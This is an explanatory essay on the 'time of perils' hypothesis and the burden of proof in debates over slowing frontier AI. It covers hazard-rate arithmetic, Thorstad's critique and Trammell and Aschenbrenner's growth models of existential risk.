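# The "time of perils" hypothesis and the burden of proof in debates over slowing frontier AI

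## What the hypothesis says and why speed matters

The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level and stay there if humanity survives the present period. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Supporters of the hypothesis usually say the dangerous period began with the invention of nuclear weapons and expect it to last no more than a few centuries.

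The hypothesis matters for AI policy because it implies that the pace of technology affects whether humanity survives. If the world is dangerous for as long as the period lasts, a shorter period means less exposure to risk. But some of the danger may come from the transition itself, above all from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In that case, hurrying could cause a catastrophe.

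### Where the idea came from

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history" and humanity's "most dangerous and decisive period". MacAskill collects these remarks in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) and notes that Parfit's writings contain no argument for them.

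The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), which imagines a progression that might unfold on many planets. Life forms, intelligent beings evolve, and science gives them the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations then limit what may be done and survive, while others perish. Sagan thought humanity had only just reached this stage, as the first species on Earth able to wipe itself out. It was also the first able to leave the planet, and he saw self-sufficient settlements on other worlds as insurance.

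Sagan used that coincidence to answer the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who had reasoned from the age of the human species alone that it would probably last at least another 12 years and at most 8 million. Sagan's reply already outlined the hypothesis. He argued that a period with both new powers was not typical, so the short-term outlook was worse than Gott's figures implied, but the long-term outlook was better if the species survived the short term.

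*The Precipice* (Ord 2020) develops the idea at book length. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself, while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". He considers this gap unsustainable and argues that over the next few centuries humanity will either act to protect its future or, in all likelihood, lose it. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord explained that the precipice of the title is a narrow ledge people have to walk along, rather than a cliff they can simply pull back from. The image leaves the right pace open, since a walker on a ledge has reason to avoid both lingering and running.

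MacAskill, who sets out the view without endorsing it, mentions two possible reasons the danger might end. Wisdom may catch up with technology, or humanity may spread out among the planets and become less fragile. The researcher Carl Shulman relies more on technology. *Time of perils*, on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, reproduces his list, which includes cheap detection and sterilisation against pathogens, local production that can regrow after a disruption, and settlements in space. It also includes aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably acts as its developers intend, which Shulman expects to block threats from misaligned AI and many other sources.

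How much speed helps depends on which of these answers is right. Faster technological progress brings a technological exit sooner, but it does much less to hasten one that depends on laws, institutions and good judgement, which may develop at their own pace.

### Hazard rate, cumulative risk and survival

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year, about 2 of every 1,000 civilisations that reached the start of a year would not reach the end of it.

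Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time. If *h(s)* is the hazard rate at time *s*, the cumulative risk up to time *t* is

*H(t)* = ∫₀ᵗ *h(s)* ds,

and the probability of surviving to time *t* is

*S(t)* = e^(−*H(t)*).

With a constant hazard, the cumulative risk *H* is the annual rate multiplied by the number of years. The exponential appears because survival chances multiply. At a risk of 0.2 percent each year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.998^100, or about 0.819. The formula gives the same answer, since *H* is 0.2 and e^(−0.2) is about 0.819. *H* can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. Over 1,000 years at the same rate it reaches 2, which leaves a survival chance of about 13.5 percent.

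If the annual risk of existential catastrophe (the hazard rate) never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain. At 0.2 percent a year, the chance of surviving 5,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. At a rate twenty times lower, the chance of surviving 100,000 years is about the same. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) states mathematically that long-run survival is possible only if cumulative risk, the total area under the hazard rate curve, is finite.

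For humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely, the hazard also has to fall fast enough. Suppose it starts at 0.2 percent a year and halves every century, falling to a half of its initial value after 100 years, a quarter after 200 and an eighth after 300. The cumulative hazard, the area under the curve, then never exceeds about 0.29, and humanity has a 75 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Now suppose instead that the hazard falls to a half of its initial value after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on. This hazard also approaches zero, but the area under the curve grows without limit. The chance of survival is about 40 percent after 10,000 years and 16 percent after a million, and it keeps falling towards zero. The two curves would be hard to tell apart over the first few centuries.

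Surviving "indefinitely" is too strict a test for practical purposes, because natural events will presumably end humanity at some point. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave such events out of their calculation and cite an estimate that the risk from them is below 1 in 870,000 a year. Ord calls the goal existential security, meaning that existential risk is low and stays low. The forum post *What is existential security* describes two ways to meet this condition. The yearly risk may keep trending downwards, or it may settle at an extremely low and roughly stable level. In the second case catastrophe still happens eventually, but it may take a very long time. At a risk of one in a million a year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting another 690,000 years.

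### State risk and transition risk

The arithmetic so far treats danger as building up over time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014) that complicates this. State risk accrues for as long as the world stays in a given condition, while transition risk comes from making a change. Bostrom called the second kind "step risk", but this account uses Ord's term.

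Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient faces a small risk of a fatal attack each day. This is a state risk, because it accumulates for as long as the patient waits. The operation carries a transition risk, a much larger risk of death that is confined to the surgery itself. Waiting for a better surgeon may make the operation safer, but the disease remains dangerous in the meantime.

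Nuclear arsenals are the standard technological example of a state risk. Each year that countries keep weapons ready for use brings another chance of war or error. Ord recounts a close call from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On October 27, 1962, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59, under depth charges and out of radio contact, ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to launch, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused. Building a new kind of AI is the usual example of a transition risk. If its makers cannot control it, the harm comes from building it, however long that took.

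EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* says that people have some reason to end a state risk as soon as possible, but that a transition risk creates no general presumption for going sooner or later. The timing of a transition matters if waiting changes how dangerous the step is. A few more years might go into testing and better methods of control, or into a race that leaves the leading developers less careful.

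The same entry associates natural risks with states and human-made risks with transitions, and argues that most existential risk comes from transitions because human-made risks are the larger group. That inference is weak because some human-made risks, such as nuclear arsenals, are state risks. A single technology can also bring both kinds of risk, since even a successful first deployment of powerful AI might leave many people able to misuse it.

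A permanent halt also differs from a delay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a model by the economist Charles Jones in which each advance in technology is like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. If each advance carries the same risk whenever it happens, speeding up or delaying the advances leaves the total risk unchanged, and only giving some of them up reduces it. But a society that stops permanently remains in the state it has reached, and if the hazard there is above zero, the earlier result applies and catastrophe is eventually certain.

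### A worked example

Suppose humanity must get through a dangerous period that would last 100 years at the present pace of progress, with a constant hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year. Cumulative risk is 0.2, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 percent. If faster progress shortens the period to 50 years at the same yearly hazard, cumulative risk falls to 0.1 and the chance of catastrophe is nearly halved, to about 9.5 percent.

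If the stretch ends with a single step that carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe at either speed, such as the first use of a superintelligent system, both totals rise but the fast crossing is still safer. The slow crossing can be as safe only if the extra 50 years reduce the risk of that step.

| Crossing time | Risk during the stretch | Risk of the step | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 9.5% | 10% | 18.6% |
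| 100 years | 18.1% | 10% | 26.3% |
| 100 years | 18.1% | 5% | 22.2% |
| 100 years | 18.1% | 0.5% | 18.5% |

To break even, the additional half-century has to cut the risk of the step from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent, so halving it is not enough. The strength of this case for speed depends heavily on the assumed hazard. With a hazard of 0.02 percent a year, a tenth as high, 50 more years of exposure add only about 1 percentage point of risk, and going slowly breaks even once the step risk falls from 10 percent to about 9.1 percent. People who agree on the mathematics can therefore recommend opposite policies because they assume different hazards.

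In the debate over AI, the corresponding figure is the background risk, meaning the state risk that humanity would still face while more advanced AI is delayed. It covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and any other danger that exists without the next generation of AI. The example assumes that going faster changes neither the yearly hazard nor the risk of the step, but either assumption could be wrong. Going faster might bring new weapons sooner as well as new defences, and a hurried developer might skip tests.

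### What this means for frontier AI

Frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time, could be the way out of the dangerous period, the most dangerous step in it, or both. Bostrom's 2026 paper presents it as both, since superintelligence might remove or reduce many other threats to survival but also introduces unprecedented risks.

People have disagreed for more than a decade about how the two roles compare. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group, reports that Bostrom, in his 2014 book, judged the state risk of waiting in a world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI. The notes also include an objection from Kenzi Amodei, which starts from the fact that we see no alien civilisations. Something seems to stop nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads across space. If that obstacle still lies ahead of humanity,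 it is probably not a runaway AI, because an AI that colonised the galaxy would be as visible as a civilisation that did so. Other dangers that arrive before AI would then deserve more of the worry. However, the argument works only if the obstacle lies in the future, and the obstacle may just as well lie in the past, for instance in the origin of life.

These disagreements have led to four positions that differ over slowdown, which here means any deliberate reduction in the speed of frontier AI development, up to a full pause. The positions do not form a single scale, because the first concerns the premise under debate among the other three.

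- **There is probably no time of perils.** Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that the hypothesis is probably false, which would remove the safe era that the other arguments promise to survivors.
- **Get through quickly.** Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue, from a model of economic growth, that faster technological progress across the board typically lowers the long-run chance of catastrophe.
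- **Delay briefly.** Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive today, concludes that for many assumptions the best course is to move fast towards advanced AI and then pause for a short time before full deployment.
- **Slow down for longer.** The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, wants to put off superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, and the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further and call for a global ban on advanced AI.

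## Is there a time of perils at all?

The main challenge to the hypothesis comes from the philosopher David Thorstad. He addresses people who believe that existential risk this century is very high, around 20 percent, and that reducing it is therefore astronomically more valuable than other good causes, such as fighting poverty. For the sake of argument, he grants that the risk is this high and that future lives count as much as present ones. He then shows that the first belief weakens the case for the second, because if the risk stays high, humanity probably has a short future, and people who avert one catastrophe soon face the next.

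### Why high risk does not make risk reduction more valuable

Thorstad begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, which can stand for the wellbeing of everyone alive in it. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two centuries with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

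*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1 percent it is worth 999.

Now suppose that some policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival brings the value of this century plus the expected value of the centuries after it, which is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*. The policy is therefore worth

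*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of halving this century's risk does not depend on how large the risk is. Halving a 20 percent risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survivors can expect five centuries, counting this one. Halving a 2 percent risk adds only 1 point, but survivors can expect 50 centuries, so both policies add half a century in expectation.

Even a policy that eliminated this century's risk would be worth only *v*, one century of human existence. That is enormous by ordinary standards but far below the figures advocates of existential risk reduction often quote. A policy that cut the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

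Thorstad tries several changes to the model, and in each of them a high constant risk keeps the value of reducing risk low. One change is to measure the cut in percentage points, and a one-point cut is then worth ten times as much when the risk is 2 percent as when it is 20 percent. If the hundredth century is worth 10,000 times as much as the first, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 49,950 centuries at a risk of 0.2 percent but only 4.5 at a risk of 20 percent. Even a policy that cut the risk by 90 percent in every future century would be worth just 45 centuries if the risk started at 20 percent.

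### The two conditions

A time of perils changes the result because the risk is high now and low later. In Thorstad's version, the risk is *r* per century for *N* centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, *r*ₗ. If *V*ₛ is the expected value of the safe era, which equals *v*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ, then cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*ₛ.

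The first part is the benefit during the perilous period and never exceeds *fv*. The second part is the increase in the chance of reaching the safe era, multiplied by what that era is worth. This part can be very large, but only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent, measured in centuries like this one.

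| Length of perilous period | Chance of surviving it without the cut | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In *High risk, low reward*, the 2023 version of his paper, Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first should spend heavily on staying alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

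A short perilous period also restores the intuition that a bigger danger deserves more effort. A commenter on Thorstad's forum post worked out that the larger part of the formula grows with the risk as long as the period lasts fewer than 1/*r* centuries, which is 600 years at Ord's estimate of a one in six risk. Most supporters of the hypothesis expect a shorter period than that, so if they are right about what comes afterwards, they face no conflict between high risk and high stakes.

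The longer the future people hope for, the lower the later risk must be. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines a 2013 calculation by Bostrom. Bostrom reasoned that if Earth can support 10^16 future lives over the next billion years, then lowering the chance of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. This assumes that averting a catastrophe secures the full billion years. But for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk must average less than about 2 in a million per century, which is about 100,000 times lower than 20 percent.

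### More than one dangerous period

Thorstad's model has one dangerous period and then permanent safety. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* (Muñoz Morán, 2023), a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, combines four patterns of risk with five patterns of growth in value, and measures time in years instead of centuries. One of the risk patterns has two dangerous periods with a quiet era between them, since humanity might survive the dangers of AI and later face others, such as hostile aliens.

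Muñoz Morán calculated the value of cutting the risk by a hundredth of a percent of its level for five years. If every year has the same value, the cut is worth about 18 times as much in a time of perils as under constant risk. A second dangerous period lowers the benefit by about a fifth, but it raises the benefit if the cut lasts 2,000 years, because the cut then reduces the danger in both periods. At the report's default settings, a gradual decline in risk makes the cut worth only about 5 percent more than under constant risk.

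Assumptions about how value grows matter far more. If value rises with the cube of time, as it might if humanity spread through space in all directions, the same cut in risk during a time of perils is worth about 6 million times as much as it would be if value stayed constant.

A commenter on the forum version of Rethink Priorities' report objected that the model keeps a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year even in safe eras. At that rate the chance of surviving another million years is about 1 in 10^43, so the model effectively rules out a very long future. The rate also amounts to about 1 percent a century, the level at which Thorstad's table shows little gain from a time of perils. Muñoz Morán agreed that readers should not anchor on the default figures and welcomed versions with a much lower or declining risk. The finding about a second dangerous period therefore holds for a moderately safe future,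 but it leaves open how much a second period would matter if the eras between were almost free of risk.

### Growing wealth

People who think existential risk is high usually blame new technology. Since future technology will be even more powerful, Thorstad asks why anyone should expect the danger to fall rather than rise. In 2022 he answered that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false, but in *High risk, low reward* he claims only that it is not well supported.

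He considers an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner to be among the best for the hypothesis. Aschenbrenner's 2020 model divides workers between a sector that produces consumer goods and a sector that produces safety. Risk rises with consumption, *C*, and falls with safety output, *H*, according to

risk = *δC*^*ε* *H*^(−*β*),

where *δ*, *ε* and *β* are constants. As people grow richer, an extra purchase adds less to their lives and they have more to lose from a catastrophe. They therefore move workers and research into safety. Risk climbs at first and later falls towards zero, provided that consumption does not raise it much faster than safety spending lowers it. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed a similar curve for pollution.

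Thorstad objects that consumption is the wrong cause. Burning more fuel warms the climate, but the larger dangers on most lists, engineered pathogens and misaligned AI, come from advances in technology. In the model, technology is an input to both sectors, so results about consumption may not apply to technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. A technique for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct one towards it, which Ord considers a greater risk than natural impacts.

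The argument also assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way. But safety is a global public good. Every country benefits from it whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to let others pay. Aschenbrenner has since reworked the model with Trammell, which may answer the objection about consumption, but the objection about bad policy applies to any model that assumes good policy. At most, such a model shows that a rich society could make itself safe.

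### Settlements in space

Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. Thorstad replies that natural events account for almost none of the danger. Ord estimates the existential risk from natural events at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, and the risk from all sources at 1 in 6. A superintelligent system able to take control of Earth could probably deal with a few colonists on Mars, and people able to infect everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to Mars too. Settlements around other stars would be better protected, since nothing travels faster than light and settlers might have years of warning. But humanity will not spread that far for many millennia, which is too late to keep the time of perils short.

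One commenter on Thorstad's forum post thought he underrated the protection nearby settlements would offer, since colonists would live behind airlocks in closely monitored habitats and would probably hear about a pandemic on Earth before it reached them. If every colony founded another each century, humanity might soon have ten or more, and few accidents could destroy them all. Thorstad answered that this rate of growth would produce more than a million settlements in 20 centuries, even though the nearest star is over four light years away. He added that the pathogens pessimists fear most would spread unnoticed before doing any harm, so colonists might already carry them when they heard about the pandemic.

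The same commenter made a better point about AI, which is that the danger from the first superintelligence may come only once. On this view, if humanity survives it, any hostile system built later will face a rival with a head start, and space colonies can then protect people from much of the remaining danger. Another commenter pointed out that settling space may also bring new dangers, because sending weapons between distant colonies could be easier than building trust between them.

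### Greater wisdom

Sagan and Ord both trace the danger to humanity's power having outgrown its wisdom, so becoming wiser could end it. Thorstad objects that neither explains what would make humanity so much wiser within a few centuries, or how that would reduce risk by the required amount. Bostrom has suggested that an optimist could expect prejudice to recede and people to get more used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad accepts that this may happen but considers such trends too modest to lower risk a thousandfold.

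Ord offers a more ambitious version, in which humanity as a whole acquires virtues such as patience and unity even if individuals change little. On unity, Thorstad observes that at least two countries each already contain over 15 percent of the world's people, so a world government would answer to less than seven times as many people as either of them. Even compared with a country that held only 5 percent, it would answer to 20 times as many people, and so have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. He also doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

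The calculation about unity covers only how much a government cares about the danger. It leaves out the important benefit of ending rivalry between governments, which is itself a source of danger. A united world would have no rival states to threaten with nuclear weapons or to beat in a race to build AI. Thorstad's complaint about missing details still stands, because describing how safe a united world would be gives no reason to expect one soon.

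### Stabilising technologies and superintelligent AI

Shulman replied to Thorstad's forum post with the list of technologies mentioned earlier, and argued that existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. The full list includes enough wealth and technology to withstand any natural disaster, ways for neutral countries to survive a nuclear winter, and AI police systems that could enforce a ban on war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it reaches a stable state, and then to stay there.

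Several items on the list would help even without advanced AI. However, most of them protect against known dangers, and Thorstad argued that new technologies will bring new ones. Only the last step, permanent enforcement, would keep the risk low whatever people invent later, and it depends on AI that stays reliable for an extremely long time.

Thorstad mentions Bostrom's idea that AI could place civilisation under a single authority able to manage existential risks, but sets it aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. In the forum discussion he added that if the other arguments fail, it becomes more important to be right about AI. His objections to the arguments from wealth, space and wisdom could therefore succeed without addressing the version of the hypothesis that matters most for AI policy.

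David Bernard's *Charting the precipice* (2023), written for Rethink Priorities, examines that version. It lists 18 premises that may be needed to show that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable because aligned AI will end the danger. The premises fall into four groups: risk is high now, aligned AI would lower it drastically, the resulting future would be large and good, and morality gives such a future enormous weight.

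The second group bears most directly on whether the danger would end. Aligned AI would have to be able to handle every other existential risk, including great-power war, which may be harder to prevent than natural disasters. It would have to stay aligned and stop anyone from building a misaligned system later. People with harmful aims must never gain control of it, and it would need a defence against any unforeseen danger before that danger struck. Some of these tasks might require so much surveillance that people would refuse it.

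Bernard thinks it is reasonable to give this version of the hypothesis a low probability, and warns that anyone who relies on it alone may have to act on a chance below 1 percent. For example, if all 18 premises are necessary and independent, and each is 75 percent likely, the probability that they are all true is 0.56 percent. If each is 50 percent likely, the probability is 0.00038 percent.

These figures are a poor guide to whether a time of perils exists. Bernard warns that the premises are correlated and that some may be unnecessary. For example, a system able to prevent engineered pandemics would also be better at stopping a misaligned rival. Many of the 18 premises concern other matters, such as whether animals will have good lives. The second group contains only five premises, and if each had a 75 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five hold would be about 24 percent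 even if they were independent. Someone can therefore doubt that the far future carries overwhelming moral weight and still think it fairly likely that aligned AI would make humanity safe.

### Is a small chance enough?

Shulman also argued that the hypothesis need not be close to certain for the future to be very long in expectation. If there is a 99 percent chance that risk stays at 20 percent a century forever, and a 1 percent chance that it is only one in a million a century, the first possibility adds about 4 centuries to humanity's expected future and the second adds about 10,000. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' report cites one in a million as Shulman's guess for the long run. Shulman compares this argument with a result by the economist Martin Weitzman on discount rates, the rates at which economists reduce the value of future benefits. Weitzman found that the lowest plausible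 rate dominates the average over long periods.

Thorstad agreed on the forum that even a one in a million chance of a short time of perils followed by very low risk would, on many assumptions, make existential risk reduction astronomically valuable. But he thinks each doubt reduces its advantage over the alternatives. If reducing risk looked 10^15 times better than the best alternative, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a time of perils would leave it 10^10 times better. Doubts about the ethical theory, or about whether the future would be good at all, would reduce the advantage further.

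The probability must also be for the version of the hypothesis in which risk falls and stays low permanently. A world in which risk falls for 200 years and then flares up again from time to time offers much less. Thorstad adds that few quantities in nature rise quickly, fall to almost nothing and then stay there forever. He thinks people might reasonably give the hypothesis a probability below one in a billion before hearing any argument.

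That starting figure is hard to defend. One commenter pointed out that the alternatives are also strange. Humanity's long survival shows that the risk used to be low, so if it is high now, it must either stay high or fall again, and neither is obviously more natural. Another commenter replied that risk might rise and fall repeatedly, or that large changes might be rare, in which case the present level would probably last. The first commenter conceded that such considerations might justify 90 to 99.9 percent confidence that the hypothesis is false, which is still far from a billion to one. At odds like these, Shulman's expected value argument still holds, and the dispute is about whether people should let small chances of vast benefits guide their decisions.

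Other commenters argued that survival is evidence of safety. A civilisation that has lasted 79 more centuries probably lives in a world that was safer all along, rather than one where it was lucky against a 10 percent risk every century. If people initially consider every constant level of risk equally likely, the estimated chance of extinction is one half in the first century, one third in the second and one quarter in the third, assuming civilisation survives each previous century.

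This reasoning supports hope for a long future, but it does not show that reducing risk now would be astronomically valuable. In each possible world the risk is constant, and only our estimate of it falls. Thorstad's simple model then gives the value of a proportional cut in risk as *fv* in each world, so the average is also *fv*. One commenter noted that it is easy to mistakenly combine the catastrophes averted in worlds that are always dangerous with the enormous futures of worlds that are always safe. Reducing risk today secures an enormous future only in a world that is dangerous now and becomes safe later.

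### Is a century the right unit?

Thorstad's model gives every century of the perilous period the same risk, as if all the danger were state risk. In another online discussion, a participant argued that the danger from AI is mostly transition risk, and compared it to raising a sail. A sailor may fall overboard while raising it, but has to do it only once. Suppose the attempt carries a 50 percent risk and nothing else is dangerous. Nobody knows when the attempt will come, but it has a one in three chance of happening in the next century, one in four in the century after that if it has not happened yet, and so on.

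The risk of falling overboard is then about 17 percent in the next century and still about 0.01 percent in the hundredth. The danger does not end in any particular century, yet the sailor has an even chance of staying aboard indefinitely. So a single dangerous step need not satisfy Thorstad's first condition in its usual form, since people have to survive the step only once, however late it comes.

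A critic in the same discussion replied that society is always in transition. The invention of nuclear weapons, for example, was a transition that left a permanent state risk. The first participant agreed that the image gives no reason to expect safety afterwards. This participant thought people should ask whether any achievable arrangement of society has a very low risk, and whether humanity has some chance of finding it. The critic asked why the risk could not settle at about 1 percent, and the first participant accepted that humanity's future would then be fairly short. Thorstad's second condition therefore applies to transition risk as much as to state risk.

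### What follows for AI policy

If no safe era is coming, neither faster nor slower AI development can secure a very long future. Getting past today's dangers faster would only bring later ones sooner, and a slowdown would postpone one danger while others continued. At a constant risk of 20 percent a century, humanity has about an 11 percent chance of surviving another 1,000 years. Eliminating this century's risk would raise that chance to only 13 percent.

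The choice would then depend on nearer-term effects, which can still be large. By Thorstad's formula, a slowdown that cut this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent would be worth a tenth of a century of human life. Governments would have good reason to adopt it if the losses from delayed medicines, lower income and other missed benefits were smaller than that. Faster development would likewise need earlier benefits that outweighed any added risk.

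Dropping the assumption of a safe future can greatly change such comparisons. Thorstad reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk from biological catastrophes by 1 percent. In one of their models, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved, assuming that humanity otherwise lasts a million years. If total existential risk is instead 20 percent a century, and the programme reduces biological risk only in the present century, the cost becomes $35,000 to $100,000. Thorstad puts the cost of the best global health programmes at about $100.

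Some positions on AI depend more than others on a safe future. Bostrom's case for a short delay counts only people alive today, so Thorstad's challenge barely affects it. Supporters of a longer slowdown can also appeal to the interests of people alive today, since a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone means about 800 million expected deaths. The argument that faster growth improves humanity's long-run chances of survival is more vulnerable to Thorstad's challenge, because it works only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero.

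## The case for getting through quickly

If a safe era lies ahead, faster technological progress might get humanity there with less exposure to danger on the way. Aschenbrenner made this argument in a 2020 draft, claiming that faster growth raises risk at first but improves the chance of survival in the long run, and that even a short period of stagnation could do lasting damage. He also wrote that catastrophe may be unavoidable at any speed if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly runs into diminishing returns.

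Thorstad objected to the model's assumption that danger comes from consumption. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model so that danger comes from technology itself. The main derivations are in the December 2024 version. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive "and may easily be high".

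### When risk depends only on the level of technology

The simplest model has a single variable, the level of technology, *A*, which rises without limit. Each level has its own hazard rate, *h*(*A*), and all the danger is state risk. The hazard rate is the net effect of any dangers a level brings, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and any protections, such as better vaccines.

Technology passes through each level only once, so adding up the risk at each level gives cumulative risk. The risk at a level is the hazard there multiplied by the time humanity spends there, and the time is shorter when progress is faster. If *Ȧ* stands for the speed of progress, d*A*/d*t*, then

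*H* = ∫ *h*(*A*) d*t* = ∫ [*h*(*A*) / *Ȧ*] d*A*.

Speed is in the denominator, so faster progress through any range of levels reduces the risk from that range. A sudden jump to a higher level would remove the risk from the levels it skips.

Suppose that at the present pace humanity faces 50 years at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, then 50 years at 0.4 percent, and no danger after that. The annual hazards sum to 0.25, which gives about a 22 percent chance of catastrophe. At twice the pace, each stage lasts 25 years and the chance falls to about 12 percent. However, people living through the first 50 years would see their risk rise from 5 percent to 12 percent, because the more dangerous stage would now fall within that period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore point out that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology, even where concern for the long term is a reason to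 speed it up.

The result is different if cumulative risk is infinite. A temporary acceleration then removes only a finite amount of risk, so catastrophe remains certain, but a permanent acceleration may still help. For example, if the hazard is 1/*A* and technology, *A*, grows in proportion to time, the hazard falls too slowly for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology instead grows with the square of time, cumulative risk is finite and indefinite survival becomes possible.

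In this model, acceleration either improves the chance of long-run survival or leaves it at zero. But if the hazard keeps rising with technology, faster progress brings catastrophe sooner, so anyone who values the years before it has a reason to go slowly.

Permanent stagnation is eventually fatal here because the yearly risk always stays above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a disaster that returns the world to 1924 conditions. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to face the following century's nuclear standoffs and biological hazards again. If this happened often enough, one repeat would presumably end in catastrophe.

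So far the model gives no reason to expect higher levels of technology to be safer. If technology has raised the hazard until now, people who accelerate it are acting on what the paper calls "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

### Why a richer society might choose safety

To explain why the trend might reverse, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much consumption society gives up for safety. *A* now measures the most that society could consume, and actual consumption is *C* = *Ax*, where *x* is between 0 and 1. At *x* = 1 society gives up nothing. A lower *x* can represent bans on dangerous production methods or spending on protection, such as systems that detect pandemics early. The hazard rate is

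*h* = *h*₀*A*^*α* *x*^*β*, with *β* > *α* > 0 and *β* > 1,

where *h*₀ is a positive constant. The condition *α* > 0 means that better technology always raises the hazard if policy stays the same. This concedes the pessimist's view of technology. The condition *β* > *α* means that society can lower the hazard by holding consumption constant and putting all further gains into safety. Without it, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero. The condition *β* > 1 gives safety measures diminishing returns.

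The planner compares the wellbeing lost by consuming less with the benefit of a lower chance of catastrophe. As in the 2020 model, safety becomes more valuable relative to consumption as society grows richer. Aschenbrenner notes in *Securing posterity*, a popular version of the argument published in Works in Progress, that people today will sacrifice far more to prevent deaths than people a century ago. The planner keeps *x* at 1 while society is poor and cuts it once society is rich enough, so the hazard again follows a Kuznets curve.

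Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on *γ*, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that, with technology growing at a constant rate *g*, there are three cases:

- If *γ* is above 1, the hazard eventually falls at a rate of *g*(*β* − *α*)(*γ* − 1)/(*β* + *γ* − 1) a year, and humanity may survive indefinitely.
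- If *γ* is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/*t*, which is too slow.
- If *γ* is below 1, the hazard settles at a level above zero.

The paper cites several economic studies that put *γ* above 1. The result holds at any discount rate, so it doesn't require the planner to be especially concerned about the distant future.

If people learn that progress will soon speed up, the planner also spends more on protecting the future straight away, because the future has become more valuable. Acceleration thus lowers risk through policy as well as by shortening the time spent at each level.

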